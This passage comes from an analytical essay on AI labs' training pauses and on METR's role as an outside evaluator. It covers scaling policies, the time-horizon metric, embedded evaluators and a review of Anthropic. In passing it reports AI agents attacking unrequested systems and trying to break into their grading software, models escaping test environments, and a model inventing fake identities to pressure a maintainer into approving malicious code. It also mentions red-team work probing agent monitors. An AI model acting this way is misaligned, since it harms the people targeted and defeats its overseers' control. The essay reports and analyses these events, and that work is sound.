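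Anthropic also does not seem to have looked deluded, as Karnofsky had feared it would. Lifland complained that the delay was too small. But people had become much more worried about AI since February. In the Hugging Face incident, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the software grading them. After that, Anthropic needed less evidence of its own to justify a delay.

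The rise in the share price is a reason to be cautious about treating the delay as a signal, because investors evidently didn't think it would cost much. The price may also have moved for other reasons. Rumours about Anthropic and encryption had been circulating all weekend, and Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay.

A pause of a few weeks is a weak test of the warning. The leading companies are a few months apart, so a lab that paused for six weeks could lose half its lead but would probably still be among them. Everyone also expected the work to start again, as they did when flu virologists paused their research in 2012. A lab that stopped for a year would fall behind its rivals and have to rely on older models for most of its research. It might also lose the researchers who joined it to work on new models.

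#### Did rivals follow?

OpenAI announced the first pause, and Anthropic disclosed its own about two weeks later. Nolan wrote that the two seemed to be competing to show which was more attuned to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. OpenAI, not Anthropic, started what looks like a race to the top, and did so after the worst incident of the summer. Each company also had its own incident, so Anthropic might have paused even if OpenAI had not. CyberScoop reported that models from Google and Meta had also escaped their test environments, but neither company appears to have announced a pause.

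Amodei's proposals have had a warmer response than his example. Karpf noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both reacted favourably to the September essay. Amodei wrote that a White House accord had since recommended steps similar to one Anthropic had taken alone, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. But by early December, no rival seems to have matched the six-week delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan in September that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions by companies.

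Amodei now wants Congress to provide it. He would let a federal agency block the training or release of a model until its safeguards are good enough. He prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards companies for making their models safer. Karnofsky's view of regulators implies that such a law has a better chance now that two companies have paused and done well afterwards. Democrats won control of the House in November, and their leader has called AI regulation a top priority. The new Congress meets in January, around the time Anthropic hopes to resume training.

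## METR, an evaluator that builds no frontier models

Amodei proposes a federal agency with the power to block models. The agency would need people who can judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and it might look for them at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and has never built one. If an organisation had to build a technology to shape its safety norms, METR should have had almost no effect on the norms for frontier models.

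METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Longterm Wiki. METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. It is funded mostly by donations, and received commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from such employees, except senior decision-makers, if those donations made up less than half its funding. AI companies still give METR a lot of free access to their models.

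METR doesn't appear to publish how many of its staff came from AI companies. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at those companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those people. METR's case can therefore help show whether an organisation has to build frontier models to be influential, but not whether METR's staff could have learned what they know without ever working at a company that builds them.

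### Where responsible scaling policies came from

METR's strongest claim to influence is its part in inventing responsible scaling policies. On 26 September 2023, when it was still ARC Evals, it published the basic components. A developer's policy should cover:

- **limits**, the dangerous abilities that would make it unsafe to continue with the current protections
- **protections**, the measures that the developer relies on to contain the danger
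- **evaluation**, the tests that should catch warning signs early
- **response**, including whether the developer is ready to pause if it can't improve its protections in time
- **accountability**, the ways for outsiders to check that the developer does what it promised

Anthropic had published its own policy a week earlier, and in the announcement it credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired it. Such acknowledgments are rare, and one from Amazon would settle whether IBM influenced it in 2020. But METR could not enforce the policies. Anthropic's promise to pause, the hardest part of METR's "response", lasted only until February 2026.

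### The time horizon

METR is best known for a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR finds it as follows:

1. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, or estimates how long they would take.
2. It runs the model on the same tasks.
3. It fits a curve to the results, because models succeed less often as tasks get longer.
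4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

If *h* is the horizon and *t* is the time a person needs for a task, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *k* sets how steeply success falls. Suppose a model has a horizon of eight hours and *k* is 1. It should complete 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks.

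In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). These figures don't show that a model can take over any job lasting 27 hours, because much of people's work has no answer that a computer can check, and the model fails about half the time on tasks of that length, which few employers would accept from a worker.

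Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* calls METR's chart of time horizons the most closely watched metric in AI, though the group campaigns for compulsory outside evaluation. In December 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute also used this kind of measure, and found that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every eight months.

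METR can calculate time horizons from models that anyone can use, so it doesn't need a company's permission. But the measure is weaker evidence of influence than the scaling policies are, because although it has changed how people talk about AI progress, no law appears to use it to set a limit.

### Embedded evaluators

METR needs permission to examine unreleased models and how companies use them, and it got a good deal of this access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR staff also spent three weeks at Anthropic, and later three weeks at OpenAI with a researcher from another non-profit, trying to get past the systems that monitor the companies' own agents. They found new weaknesses in both companies' systems.

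In these cases the evaluators visited, whereas an embedded evaluator stays and has ongoing access like an employee's. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to having a team of embedded evaluators, who would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

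A month later Anthropic announced that METR's team had started. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses adopt Claude. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part, but it would struggle to work without free access to models.

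No other company appears to have made the same commitment by early December. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but they could do that without giving anyone the same access as an employee. Amodei now wants Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory, which no government has done yet.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

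METR's longest review of a company ran from 12 August, before Amodei made his commitment, to 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for those eleven weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). They held about fifteen interviews, and Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, headcount, its own estimates of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

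METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
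| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Calculation including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

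These results bear on a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatic acceleration", roughly two years of progress in one. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup factor just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

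In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. But anyone who read only the public report would have thought Anthropic was further from its own threshold than its private figures suggested.

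On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR probably contributed to this disclosure, although Anthropic had the underlying data all along.

In May, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small survey about using the model, and had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, and expected Anthropic to revise the report.

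### Access by consent

The public can't check most of METR's reasoning about the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the research down. METR could freely share its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence.

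Anthropic also controlled what METR examined. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny also reports that one member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review the person's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticized redactions.

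Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the arrangement can't work because METR has too few staff, its people are too close to Anthropic's to pass the independence tests that accountants must meet, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He is right that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. His claim about independence looks somewhat weaker since November, when METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on a figure that mattered to the company shortly before its shares began trading. But METR's criticism could still be very useful to Anthropic as a way to look open, even if METR is only as tough as Anthropic allows, and nobody outside can tell what METR would have written with the evidence restored.

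The redactions also limit METR's influence over norms across the industry. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had argued in September that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Social and legal barriers make it hard for AI companies to share details privately with competitors, so they learn about each other's safety work mostly from public information. Outside scientists also need the evidence to help write standards, and they stand to gain less from faster development than company employees do. METR's findings about Anthropic do little to meet these needs, because other developers have the conclusion without most of the evidence behind it.

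Congress could get around the problem by subpoenaing Anthropic for the full assessment, a proposal Mowshowitz (2026) supports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department, and ministers have given it a mandate to test advanced models. But no British law obliges a company to hand one over, so the institute relies on agreements, starting with promises that leading developers made at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet let it test a model before release. Later that year, it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

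A government is harder to shut out than a non-profit, because it can respond by passing a law. The institute can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission, as it did with Moonshot's Kimi K3.

In one of METR's tests, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. That was one of the two incidents behind Anthropic's pause in training last summer. METR builds no frontier models, but it helped cause a pause at a lab that does, if only by running the test.

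### Could a lab that stopped do this work?

A lab that gave up frontier development would at first be well placed to evaluate other companies' models. METR's study of Anthropic took only about half a person-year, and a former lab would have many people who had trained frontier models. Keeping them would be harder. Barnes has complained that METR struggles to recruit because AI companies pay so much, and a lab with no new models to sell would have the same problem. Its staff's knowledge would also go out of date quickly if companies now fit two years of progress into one. They would need regular contact with people still building frontier models to maintain even interactional expertise.

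Computing power is less of an obstacle, since testing a model takes much less of it than training one. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used ten working days of access to the model, with its reasoning visible, and scores on 212 benchmarks that Anthropic supplied. But the cost of human labour is rising. To time people on a 27-hour task, an evaluator has to pay each of them for more than three working days.

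A lab that gave up risky research would probably find access to its rivals' internal models the hardest thing to get. Four competing companies gave METR that access in the same few weeks of 2026, and it's hard to imagine them giving it to each other. OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's models in 2025, but those models were already public. A lab that had only paused its research, or that still sold its old models, would remain a competitor. Rivals would be more likely to give it access if it had stopped competing for good and could show that it had nothing to gain from their secrets.

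A lab would almost have to stop building frontier models to take on this role. As a former rival, it would probably have to accept even more redactions than METR did, at least for the first few years.
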